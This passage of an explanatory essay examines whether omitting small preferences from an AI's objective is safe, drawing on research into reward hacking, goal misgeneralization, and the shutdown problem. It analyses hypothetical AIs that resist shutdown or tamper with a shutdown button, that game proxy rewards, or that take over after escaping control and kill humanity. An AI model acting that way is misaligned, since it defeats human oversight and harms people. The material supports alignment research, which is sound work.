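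The designer may have had good evidence that floor space hardly mattered. Suppose that existing factories all had s between 0.5 and 1. Across these factories, the crowding term varies by 0.01, from −0.02 to −0.01, while output varies by 0.5. A designer who asked for a swing weight, as decision analysts recommend, would have found that floor space was worth one fiftieth as much as output. That ratio is correct for those factories, but it doesn't apply to a factory with s = 0.001.

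Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure an attribute's importance in the current state by its sensitivity, which is the utility gained from a little more of it divided by the resources this uses. The sensitivity of output is always 1. The sensitivity of floor space is 0.01/s², which is 0.04 at s = 0.5, 1 at s = 0.1 and 10,000 at s = 0.001. The agent causes this increase by using up floor space that was plentiful. Deleting the attributes with the lowest sensitivity is therefore reasonable for small changes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a guarantee of this kind near the starting state. Further away, the ranking of attributes by sensitivity can reverse.

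If the coefficient were 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the best s would be 0.01 instead of 0.1, and true utility would reach −9 at s = 0.00001. Omitting a preference 100 times weaker does the same damage when floor space can fall 100 times lower. The example also satisfies the compactness condition if one measures floor space by its logarithm, which falls without limit as s approaches zero.

### Low average error does not mean low regret

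A utility function learned from examples is usually tested by its average prediction error, and the factory's proxy would do well on this test. For s between 0.5 and 1, it overstates true utility by 0.01 to 0.02, and subtracting a constant of 0.015, which changes no choices, reduces the error to at most 0.005. Even if the examples are spread evenly over every size from 0.001 to 1, the uncorrected proxy is wrong by only 0.07 on average. The regret is still 9.8, because the agent picks the size where the error is largest rather than a random one.

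*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in training language models. A reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Even if the reward model is accurate on average for the comparisons in its data, optimization may concentrate on answers it overrates.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this overoptimization as a shift in the data. The reward model learns from the answers of an early version of the language model, but training moves the language model steadily away from that version. In experiments on summarization and chatbot tasks, retraining the reward model at intervals, with the examples reweighted to match the current language model, gave significantly better results than the baseline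 methods. This supports the explanation, though the reward models' errors may not have come from omitted preferences.

An agent can also fail to learn a preference because the preference makes too little difference in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers training that maximizes expected value but accepts any policy within a small tolerance of the best. The paper proves that such training can accept a policy that pursues the wrong goal once the situations change. Suppose that one training example in 100,000 is a factory where ignoring floor space lowers utility by 9.8. The average loss is 0.000098, so training with a tolerance of 0.0001 may accept an agent that ignores floor space. If the agent is then used only in such factories, it loses 9.8 every time. The paper also proves that a policy whose worst-case expected regret is close to the lowest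 possible must avoid this failure.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a limit on the frequency of a proxy's errors can guarantee. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, which the designer values at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 makes the agent cause the crash. With ten switches, a proxy could be right about 1,023 of the 1,024 settings and still lead to the worst outcome. For continuous worlds, the paper proves that a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how strictly the designer limits the size and frequency of errors. The proof constructs one by adding a narrow spike to the true utility function at its worst point.

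They also show that including every attribute may not be enough. A restaurant agent may care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but weight them so differently from its designer that it sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The same can happen to floor space if the designer keeps it in the utility function but gives it a badly wrong weight.

These proofs show that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues do not estimate how often training would produce one, and they describe the spike as not particularly natural. Deleting a small preference also cannot create a spike just anywhere, because the resulting error is exactly the deleted term. The factory is dangerous because its deleted term, 0.01/s, grows without limit as s approaches zero.

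A small error can also do a lot of harm if its effect is repeated. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that can reach a goal with a reward of M only by passing through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1, and must then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose M is 20, the wait averages 100 steps, and the proxy reward mistakenly gives the unpleasant state a value of 1. Under the proxy, repeatedly pursuing the goal earns about 0.2 per step and staying in the unpleasant state earns 1, so the agent stays there and its true reward is −1 at every step. The error in this example is a wrong reward, not an omission, but a designer who omits a small preference should also consider how many times the agent can incur the loss.

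### Weak agents, free resources and high lower bounds

The argument against dropping a preference is weaker when the agent optimizes weakly. If the factory starts at s = 0.5, an agent that ignores floor space initially raises true utility from 0.48 to 0.8. True utility falls back to 0.48 only when s reaches 0.02, so an agent that stops before then leaves the designer better off than at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) obtains a similar result in a more general model. Under its conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, catastrophe requires a very capable agent, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The paper adds that most examples of reward hacking in earlier work, where an agent exploited a flaw in its objective, were benign.

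Neth also points out that Theorem 1 concerns the long run and doesn't establish how soon true utility starts to fall. He still thinks the problem is especially relevant to AI systems, because developers often train them under strong optimization pressure and may deploy them on a very large scale.

The omitted attribute must also compete with the others for resources. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model it always does, because C rises with every attribute. In a real factory, output would eventually fall if workers had too little room, so an agent that cared only about output would keep some floor space, but only as much as helped output. It might keep less if it found a way to produce the same goods with fewer workers, even though the designer's preference had not changed.

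How far the attribute can fall matters most when the preference for it is very small, and Neth criticizes Theorem 2 on this point. The theorem shows harm only if some lower bound is low enough, which may not hold in the actual world. The compactness condition also excludes every utility function that has a minimum, although optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

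Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that every truly best state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that an agent optimizing the proxy misses the best state. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its lower bound and that every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the current state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing.

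Neth finds these conditions plausible when the omitted attributes contribute significantly to value, but someone who wants to drop a small preference denies that they do. In his example with happiness and beauty, both conditions fail if beauty has a weight of 0.01 and cannot go below 0, because the best state has no beauty. The factory satisfies both conditions when s starts at 0.5 and has a lower bound of 0.001, because no feasible output makes up for losing nearly all the floor space. The coefficient is 0.01 in both cases, so the designer cannot tell from it which preference is safe to drop.

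The regret bound from the case for dropping a preference also holds for the factory, but the designer has to calculate it over every size the agent can choose. Between s = 0.001 and s = 1, the crowding term varies by 9.99, so the regret of 9.8 is within the bound. If the agent could not go below 0.05, the term would vary by 0.19 and the regret would be 0.05. If it could not go below 0.5, ignoring floor space would cause no regret, because the smallest factory allowed would also be the best one allowed.

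## The case for keeping it: small preferences decide near-ties and can be cheap to satisfy

A slight preference can also decide an ordinary choice when two options are otherwise almost equally good. Someone else, like the future tenant of the building, may have far more at stake in that choice than the agent does.

### The value changes smoothly but the choice jumps

Let M(w) be the highest utility the building agent can reach when floor space has weight w:

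M(w) = the largest value of V + w·f among the designs on offer

For any one design, V + w·f is a straight line in w with slope f. The best attainable utility, M(w), is the height of the highest line at w, so M is continuous. Because f lies between 0 and 1, M(w) exceeds M(0) by at most w, so it approaches M(0) as w shrinks to zero.

The chosen design changes abruptly as the weight w increases. Design A has a V of 0.800 and an f of 0.2, and design F has a V of 0.797 and an f of 0.9. Their scores, V + wf, are equal when 0.7w = 0.003, so F scores higher than A once w exceeds about 0.00429.

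| w | U of A | U of F | Agent builds | Floor space (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80000 | 0.79700 | A | 120 |
| 0.0040 | 0.80080 | 0.80060 | A | 120 |
| 0.0043 | 0.80086 | 0.80087 | F | 190 |
| 0.0100 | 0.80200 | 0.80600 | F | 190 |

As the weight rises from 0.0040 to 0.0043, the best attainable utility rises by 0.00007 and the building grows by 70 square metres. If A and F had exactly the same V, their lines would cross at w = 0, and moving the weight from −0.000001 to 0.000001 would switch the agent from the smaller design to the larger.

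Suppose an agent is choosing between two pipeline routes that are equally good except that one runs through a village. With a weight of 0.000001 on leaving the village alone, the agent takes the empty route and gives up nothing. Without that weight, it may as well toss a coin, and its expected loss is 0.0000005 by the full utility function. If keeping the village is worth 1 to the people who live there, their expected loss from the coin toss is 0.5, a million times as much.

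### What it would cost an AI to spare humanity

The best-known version of this argument concerns a powerful AI that has escaped human control and cares about people only very slightly. Suppose its utility from its other goals is proportional to the share of available resources it spends on them, with a maximum of 1. Sparing humanity uses up a share c, and humanity's survival is worth w to the AI. It gets 1 − c + w if it spares people and 1 if it doesn't, so it spares them whenever

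w > c

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a value for c in his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap so that light still reaches Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. This share is r²/(4d²), where r is Earth's radius (6,400 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometres). An AI that cared about nothing else on Earth would leave the gap if it gave human survival a weight above roughly one part in 2.2 billion.

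How much an AI would give up by sparing people depends on what sparing them involves. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Diminishing returns would also reduce the AI's loss. If its utility rose with the square root of its resources, giving up a small share c of them would lower its utility by a fraction of only about c/2.

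### Would an AI care even that much?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, also of MIRI, considers an AI for which w is exactly zero, so it would not accept even a small loss to spare people. Soares argues that it would take the energy in both the biosphere and the Sun, since it doesn't have to choose between them, and that it would have a reason to get rid of people who might build a competing superintelligence.

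Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the interesting case is a weight slightly above zero. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay, since keeping Earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Because the gain is so small, he wrote, "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would outweigh it. This applies equally to a slight preference for humans to be dead.

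Christiano thinks an AI is fairly likely to care slightly about humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they doubt exist. He expects preferences to form messily, so there are many ways an AI could end up caring a little about the civilization that built it. He also thinks the AI might gain from cooperating with others who want humans alive. He estimates about a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, whereas Soares's argument suggested near certainty.

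The 50 per cent is still high because c can rise. If several AIs are fighting, one that delays for a few days may lose a large part of what it would otherwise win. Suppose that keeping Earth livable adds one percentage point to an AI's chance of losing everything to a rival. Then c is 0.01, and a weight of a millionth, which is more than enough when only sunlight is at stake, is 10,000 times too small. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He adds that a weak AI might kill many people while taking over, and that an AI may have other preferences incompatible with human survival, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a data centre.

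Soares replies that it is moderately likely an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but that it might satisfy this preference with an optimized facsimile. He suggests that people who set out to preserve nature might well change it deeply to end the suffering of wild animals. Suppose the AI's slight preference gives existing humans a score of 0.6 and some redesigned replacement a score of 1, and both take the same resources to maintain. The AI then prefers the replacement by 0.4w. Raising w makes this worse, because the condition w > c determines only whether the AI will spend resources on what it cares about.

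Whether the AI would choose the facsimile depends on the form of its preference. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI formed from human culture might acquire respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. This value would give the AI a reason to leave existing humans alone but no reason to create humans if there were none, so a replacement wouldn't satisfy it at all. In his post, however, Soares argues that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives reflection and great capability, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem.

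Yudkowsky's essay argues against a cruder claim, that an AI would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is big. Asking for Earth's sunlight is like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and he won't hand it over merely because it is a small share. MIRI's essay accepts that he could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to, but gives a reason to doubt that a random small preference would happen to favour us. Even if Arnault spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before buying three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. But if an AI had learned its preferences from human material, they would not be a random draw from all possible preferences, which is Christiano's point about messy formation.

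Trade doesn't obviously help, because it adds to w only the amount by which the AI's gains from dealing with humans exceed what it could make from the same sunlight itself. Yudkowsky compares people in this position to horses, which could still work after cars arrived but could not always earn their hay.

So Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on the inequality but disagree about w. Estimates of the result have shifted accordingly. Commenting under Soares's post, Ryan Greenblatt first put the chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, then lowered it to perhaps 20 per cent. He called the original figures extremely rough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with strange, alien drives might still decline to seize power, but he shares their alarm about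 relying on that.

Many arguments for catastrophe start from the claim that survival helps an AI achieve almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this doesn't settle what an AI with several goals will do, because one of them may be respect for human welfare. People who predict catastrophe must therefore assume that the AI gives human welfare no final value or that its other goals can often outweigh the prospect of a catastrophe. It is fair to ask them to defend this, but an AI that gave human welfare a weight of a trillionth would satisfy the second assumption whenever avoiding catastrophe meant giving up more than a trillionth of what it could otherwise achieve. Nobody has yet found a way to measure so small a weight in an AI system, and ordinary behaviour would seldom reveal it.

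### Indifference to shutdown is a knife edge

A very small preference about being switched off can also decide what an AI does. Designers would like an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) examined utility functions meant to achieve this by making the agent exactly indifferent between running and being shut down. They concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to have all the properties they wanted.

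Suppose that running and being shut down are each worth 0.6 to an agent. If the agent leaves its shutdown button alone, the probability that someone presses it is 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, and all three actions have an expected utility of 0.6. If running becomes better by 0.000001, lowering the probability is worth 0.6000009, leaving the button alone 0.6000005, and raising the probability 0.6000001, so the agent reliably lowers it. If being shut down had improved instead, the agent would reliably raise it.

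Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that this doesn't depend on expected utility. His first theorem covers agents that look at least one step ahead and prefer better chances of better outcomes, among other conditions. If such an agent prefers running to being shut down, it tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it prefers being shut down, it tries to get the button pressed.

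His second theorem shows how rarely an agent can avoid both preferences. Assume that the agent's preferences are transitive, don't depend on which other options are available, and are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life X and a long life Y. If X⁺ is even slightly better than X, the agent prefers X⁺ to X and therefore to Y. In the same way, it prefers any slight improvement on Y to X.

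In Thornley's example, an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Each of the 6 short lives can tie with at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or not pressed.

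Tampering with a shutdown button takes time and energy, which should deter an agent that would gain only 0.0000004 from it. But this protects the button only while the agent has little to gain from staying on. Thornley's third theorem concerns agents that will give up something now for more later, as any useful agent must. Suppose an agent is indifferent between discovering 5 facts today and 5 tomorrow, and discovering 5 today and then being shut down. Suppose it is also patient enough to prefer 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 on each day. By transitivity, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today and a shutdown, so it will give up a fact today if that lets it stay on and discover 7 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more.

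A second small preference might protect it. The theorem on tampering assumes that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button or leaves it alone, not about the interference itself. Thorstad points out that an agent which cares about human wishes would distinguish between ignoring a request to shut down and honouring it. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. In the numerical example, an extra weight of 0.000001 on leaving the button alone exceeds the gain from interfering. If running were worth 0.5 more than being shut down, however, the weight would have to exceed 0.2. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident they had trained a strong and general enough aversion to tampering, because "tampering" is a complicated concept and developers can't yet reliably explain what their systems have learned.

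### Compensating the agent for being shut down

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, tries to hold the agent on the knife edge by recalculating its utility whenever the balance shifts. His scenario is an AI wired to explosives, which would normally try to seize the detonator. Let u be its original utility function. The new function v is equal to u in worlds where the explosives don't go off, and in worlds where they do it is

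v = u − (expected u if they go off) + (expected u if they don't)

Both expectations apply to the same history up to the event. If running is worth 0.8 and destruction 0.1, the agent gets a bonus of 0.7 in every world where it is destroyed, which brings the average there to 0.8. If running improves to 0.9, the bonus rises to 0.8. A slight improvement therefore doesn't break the tie. Armstrong proves that the agent makes the same decisions before the event whatever the event's probability. Thornley's second theorem doesn't apply to this agent because its preferences change with the options available.

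The proof has conditions. Armstrong recommends tying the explosives to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent cannot change. If the agent worked out that the explosives were certain to go off, the formula would require the value of continuing in a world that cannot exist, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. Humans also probably couldn't sort all possible worlds by their history, and Armstrong calls leaving the task to the AI potentially dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might keep the bonus but raise the value of defecting in worlds where the event never happens.

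A perfectly indifferent agent also has no reason to maintain the shutdown button. If the wire breaks, repairing it takes resources and gains the agent nothing, yet Soares and colleagues list a tendency to repair safety measures among their requirements for a cooperative system. The designer would want the agent to have a small preference for a working button, which perfect indifference rules out.

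### Leaving the comparison incomplete

Thornley instead gives up completeness, so an agent may have no preference between two options without being indifferent between them. He calls this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, it can remain when one of the options improves. A person may be unable to rank working as a teacher against working as a sailor, and still be unable to after the sailor's pay goes up by a pound.

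The proposal is to train agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would then prefer 5 facts to 4 whether its life is short or long, but have no preference in any of the 36 pairs that mix a short life with a long one. Suppose that allowing a shutdown gives it a 90 per cent chance of a short life with 4 facts and a 10 per cent chance of a long life with 10. Resisting takes the time needed to find one fact but reverses the chances, so the agent has a 10 per cent chance of a short life with 3 facts and a 90 per cent chance of a long life with 9.

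| | Facts in a short life | Facts in a long life | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Resist | 3 | 9 | 8.4 |

An agent that maximizes the expected number of facts resists shutdown. An agent that compares the options separately at each length allows it, because allowing it yields 4 facts rather than 3 in the short life and 10 rather than 9 in the long one. It would do the same if the long life contained 1,000 facts. Resisting loses one fact at either length, and that small loss alone makes this second agent allow shutdown.

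Thorstad objects that this agent is indifferent to time it could put to good use. In experiments he discusses, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, using a reward that encouraged them to vary how long they lived. The agents came close to the best possible score both for choosing lengths evenly and for collecting coins at whatever length they got. But an ordinary agent would lengthen its life whenever that led to more coins, and the trained agent does so only part of the time. Thorstad notes that the number of coins it misses grows without limit as the coins in the longer life increase. The agent still gets at least half of what it could have had if it chooses evenly between two lengths, and at least a tenth if it chooses evenly among ten. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the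 word.

It also matters which preferences an agent lacks. An agent with no preference about how long it lives might still build a factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site was convenient. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an exchange of signals between a human and a machine that tries to realize the human's preferences. Its model requires preferences about outcomes to be independent of preferences about the shutdown instruction. Non-Archimedean utilities include rankings with lexical priority. If obedience came first in such a ranking, no number of facts could outweigh it, but under uncertainty the facts would then hardly ever affect a choice.

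### When a tie-breaker isn't worth having

Some small preferences are still worth dropping. The village was worth protecting because the people in it had far more at stake than the agent. When floor space matters only to the agent, the average loss from dropping that preference was 0.000008 in the earlier calculation with random pairs of designs, so a designer who could save 0.0001 in effort or mistakes by deleting it should do so. If the villagers' preference also changed the choice in only one case out of 300, with a stake of 1 each time, keeping it would save them about 0.003 per choice on average, far more than the 0.0001 saved by deleting it.

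A small preference can also determine outcomes that its designer wanted left alone. MIRI's essay describes a hypothetical AI whose training leaves it with a utility function of a hundred parts. If even one part is open-ended, so that a little more energy always satisfies it a little better, the AI has a reason to take all the Sun's light, even if the other ninety-nine need very little. Once those are satisfied, the open-ended part determines how the AI uses everything left over.

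A small preference helps only if its sign is right. An agent with no preference between the pipeline routes chooses the one through the village half the time. If its designer gives the tiny weight a minus sign instead of a plus, the agent chooses that route every time. When the designer can't tell which sign is right, including the preference is no better than letting the agent choose at random.

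## Whether small omissions add up

Over the original range of sizes, leaving out floor space can reduce the building agent's utility by at most 0.01 in any one choice. But a designer who leaves out floor space will probably leave out other minor attributes for the same reason, and the agent will make more than one choice. These small losses can add up, so a preference that is safe to leave out of a single choice may not be safe to leave out along with a hundred others, or over a hundred years of choices.

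### Many small attributes

The test of importance comes with a warning that objectives that are negligible individually can matter together. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) make this precise for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They ask whether an agent could ever score lower on the true reward function while scoring higher on a proxy for it.

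Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room carries a reward, and the robot's total is the sum over the rooms it cleans. Let J₁(π) be the expected total under the first of two reward functions when the robot follows policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total under the second. The two functions are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

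J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no pair does, they are unhackable. A tie under either function doesn't count as a reversal. Skalse and colleagues work through four cases:

| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Policies in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
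| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

In the first case, different proxy scores are at least 1 apart. The kitchen is worth only 1, so it can produce a tie but can't reverse the ranking. In the second case, the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other two rooms together, although those two are worth 2.

Skalse and colleagues draw an informal rule from these cases that a designer may omit details as long as all of them together matter less than any one of the remaining details. The rule works when the remaining rewards are equal, but it can fail when they are nearly equal. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.005 and the kitchen 0.01. The kitchen matters far less than either of the other rooms, yet a proxy that omits it ranks the bedroom alone (1.005) above the attic and kitchen together (1), while the true rewards rank the attic and kitchen higher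 (1.01 against 1.005). If a robot may clean any set of rooms and no reward is negative, the exact condition is that the omitted rewards add up to no more than the smallest positive difference in proxy score between any two sets of rooms. This resembles the decision-gap condition, but it applies to every pair of policies instead of only the best two.

Now suppose the attic and bedroom are worth 1 each and the kitchen 0.01. Proxy scores without the kitchen are 0, 1 or 2, so the smallest positive difference is 1 and the designer can safely omit the kitchen. If the designer also omits 200 more rooms worth 0.01 each, the omitted rooms are worth 2.01 together. A robot that cleans only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and one that cleans all the omitted rooms scores 0, but the first robot's true reward is lower by 1.01. The designer can safely omit up to 100 of these small rooms, but omitting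 a 101st of the same value makes the proxy hackable.

A designer who deletes the 201 small rooms one at a time may never notice that the proxy has become hackable. Before and after each deletion, every score is a multiple of 0.01, so different scores are at least 0.01 apart. Each deletion removes a room worth exactly 0.01, which is too little to reverse any preference in the previous function. All 201 deletions therefore pass the test, but the final proxy is hackable relative to the original. Skalse and colleagues note that unhackability is not transitive, so the designer has to compare each new proxy with the original function, not the previous proxy.

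They also define a stricter relation. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it never reverses a ranking, preserves every tie and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. Dropping the kitchen is a simplification when the kitchen is worth 0.01. It isn't one when all three rooms are worth 1, because the attic and kitchen tie on the true reward but not on the proxy. A simplification of a simplification is itself a simplification. A designer who required this relation at every stage would have stopped at the first small room, because deleting it breaks its tie with the other small rooms. Applying the test room by room can be too cautious, though. With only 50 small rooms, deleting them all at once is a simplification, but deleting just one is not.

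Omitted attributes do the most harm when they all change in the same direction. If the robot tossed a coin to decide whether to clean each of the 201 small rooms, two of its policies would typically differ by about 0.1 on those rooms, because most of the differences would cancel. But if cleaning the attic uses the whole battery, and so does cleaning all the small rooms, the robot skips every small room to clean the attic and loses 1.01. Competition for resources, which produces the result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, makes it likely that losses will line up this way.

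### Policies that act at random

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it alone. If it may also act at random, the kitchen is no longer safe to drop by this definition, even with no other small rooms in the house. Take two policies that never clean the bedroom:

| Chance of cleaning the attic | Chance of cleaning the kitchen | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
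| 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 |

The first policy scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A smaller weight doesn't prevent this. If the kitchen is worth w, a robot that raises its chance of cleaning the attic by w/2 and stops cleaning the kitchen gains w/2 on the proxy but loses w/2 of true reward overall.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general for Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves between states by taking actions, when the numbers of states and actions are finite. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem holds regardless of how actions lead from one state to another.

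The proof works because a policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. In the cleaning example, each policy corresponds to a point in a cube whose axes are the chances of cleaning the three rooms. Policies with equal true reward lie on a plane through the cube, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. If the two planes tilt differently, even slightly, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other, which is a reversal. Dropping a weight of 0.01 tilts the plane enough to make this possible.

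Considering only good policies doesn't help either. Suppose the robot always cleans the bedroom. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.995 and never cleans the kitchen, it scores 1.995 on the proxy. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.99 and always cleans the kitchen, it scores 1.99. Both scores are within 0.01 of the highest possible, but the second policy has the higher true reward, 2 compared with 1.995. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, and also when only nearly deterministic policies are considered.

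For a finite set of policies, however, every reward function has another that is unhackable with respect to it, ranks the policies differently and doesn't treat them all as equal. This holds as long as at least two of the policies lead to different behaviour. All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set. The proof gradually changes the reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and the reward function at the first tie has the required properties.

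The theorem guarantees that some proxy exists, but not that deleting the small preference will produce an acceptable one. A reward function assigns numbers to actions in states, so changing one number changes the value of several policies at once. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, which can be ranked in 24 orders without ties. Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of these. In one of the 12, a designer can make the two worst policies tie and preserve the rest of the order, but cannot do the same for the middle two. Even fewer simplifications are possible when the true reward contains many ties. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that preserves the ties must reward all three equally, so it either keeps the original ranking or makes all policies tie.

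A designer can't judge from the theorem for random policies how much to worry, because the definition of hackability treats every reversal alike, however small the loss. If the proxy omits only a kitchen worth 0.01, a policy that is better on the proxy is worse on the true reward by less than 0.01, if at all. If all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy covers only the attic, the loss can be almost 2. Both proxies are hackable, and the first would be even if the kitchen were worth a trillionth.

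Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and suggest ways to relax it. One is to count a reversal only if the loss in true reward exceeds some ε. With ε = 0.01, dropping the kitchen meets the relaxed definition even for random policies. Dropping all 201 small rooms does not, because a robot can then gain a tiny amount of proxy reward while losing nearly 2.01 in true reward. Another way is to consider how many pairs of policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. If the chance of cleaning each room is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, dropping the kitchen reverses about one in 450 pairs of policies.

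They also point out that some reversals are unlikely to matter in practice. An agent learning to wash dishes won't discover how to solve climate change, so undervaluing that behaviour in the proxy does no harm. Simple behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true reward is more worrying, because it may appear early in training, lead people to trust the proxy, and then disappear as optimization continues.

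Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will always be hackable relative to broad human values, though they caution against strong conclusions. Their theorem does imply this, but it would imply the same about an omission that nobody could ever notice, so it cannot show by itself that narrow tasks are dangerous. Showing that requires knowing how much the omitted values matter in total and whether optimization sacrifices them together.

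### Many steps

An omission can also grow because the agent repeats it. Suppose the omitted preference is worth at most 0.01 at each step. Agents in reinforcement learning usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The omitted preference can then contribute at most

0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

Call the sum in brackets S. Everything after the first term is γ times S, so S = 1 + γS, which gives

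S = 1/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, S is 100, so the total is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1. About half of this comes from the first 69 steps. With γ = 0.9 the total is at most 0.1, and with γ = 0.999 it is at most 10. If the agent doesn't discount, the total has no upper limit unless the task ends.

The regret bound for one choice grows by the same factor, so an agent that leaves out the preference can lose up to 1 over its lifetime when γ = 0.99. The loss comes close to 1 if the agent faces a near-tie on the proxy at every step. For example, if it can gain 0.000001 on the proxy at each step by giving up the full 0.01 from the omitted preference, it will do so every time, for a total discounted loss of 0.9999.

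Repetition by itself doesn't make a small preference larger relative to the others. Suppose omitting a preference loses 0.01 at each of 100 steps, for a total loss of 1. If V, the value of the other attributes, is between 0 and 1 at each step, those attributes can contribute up to 100 in total, so the omitted preference is still a hundredth as important as everything else.

Small omissions add up when the loss recurs and the gain comes only once. Suppose a smaller flat saves 0.3 in construction costs, but its tenants lose 0.01 every month. A designer who mistakenly compares the whole saving with one month's loss will build the smaller flat. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, however, the tenants' total discounted loss exceeds the saving in the 36th month and approaches 1 in the long run.

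If the agent can choose any size and V is smooth, the earlier loss of 0.00005 per choice adds up to only 0.005 at γ = 0.99. All these figures assume that the limit on the loss per step holds in every state the agent can reach. It may not hold if floor space becomes scarce, as in the factory.

### Many choices in a row

People often ignore a difference because it is too small to notice or bother with. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave up the standard assumption that indifference is transitive, arguing that nobody can discriminate utilities perfectly. Suzuki (2010) recounts Luce's example in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. Someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each of the others contains a hundredth of a cube more than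 the one before. The drinker is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but prefers the first to the last.

Luce called this pattern of preference a semiorder. A later theorem by Scott and Suppes, which Suzuki also describes, shows that for a finite set of options a semiorder is the same thing as a utility function u with a threshold δ:

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

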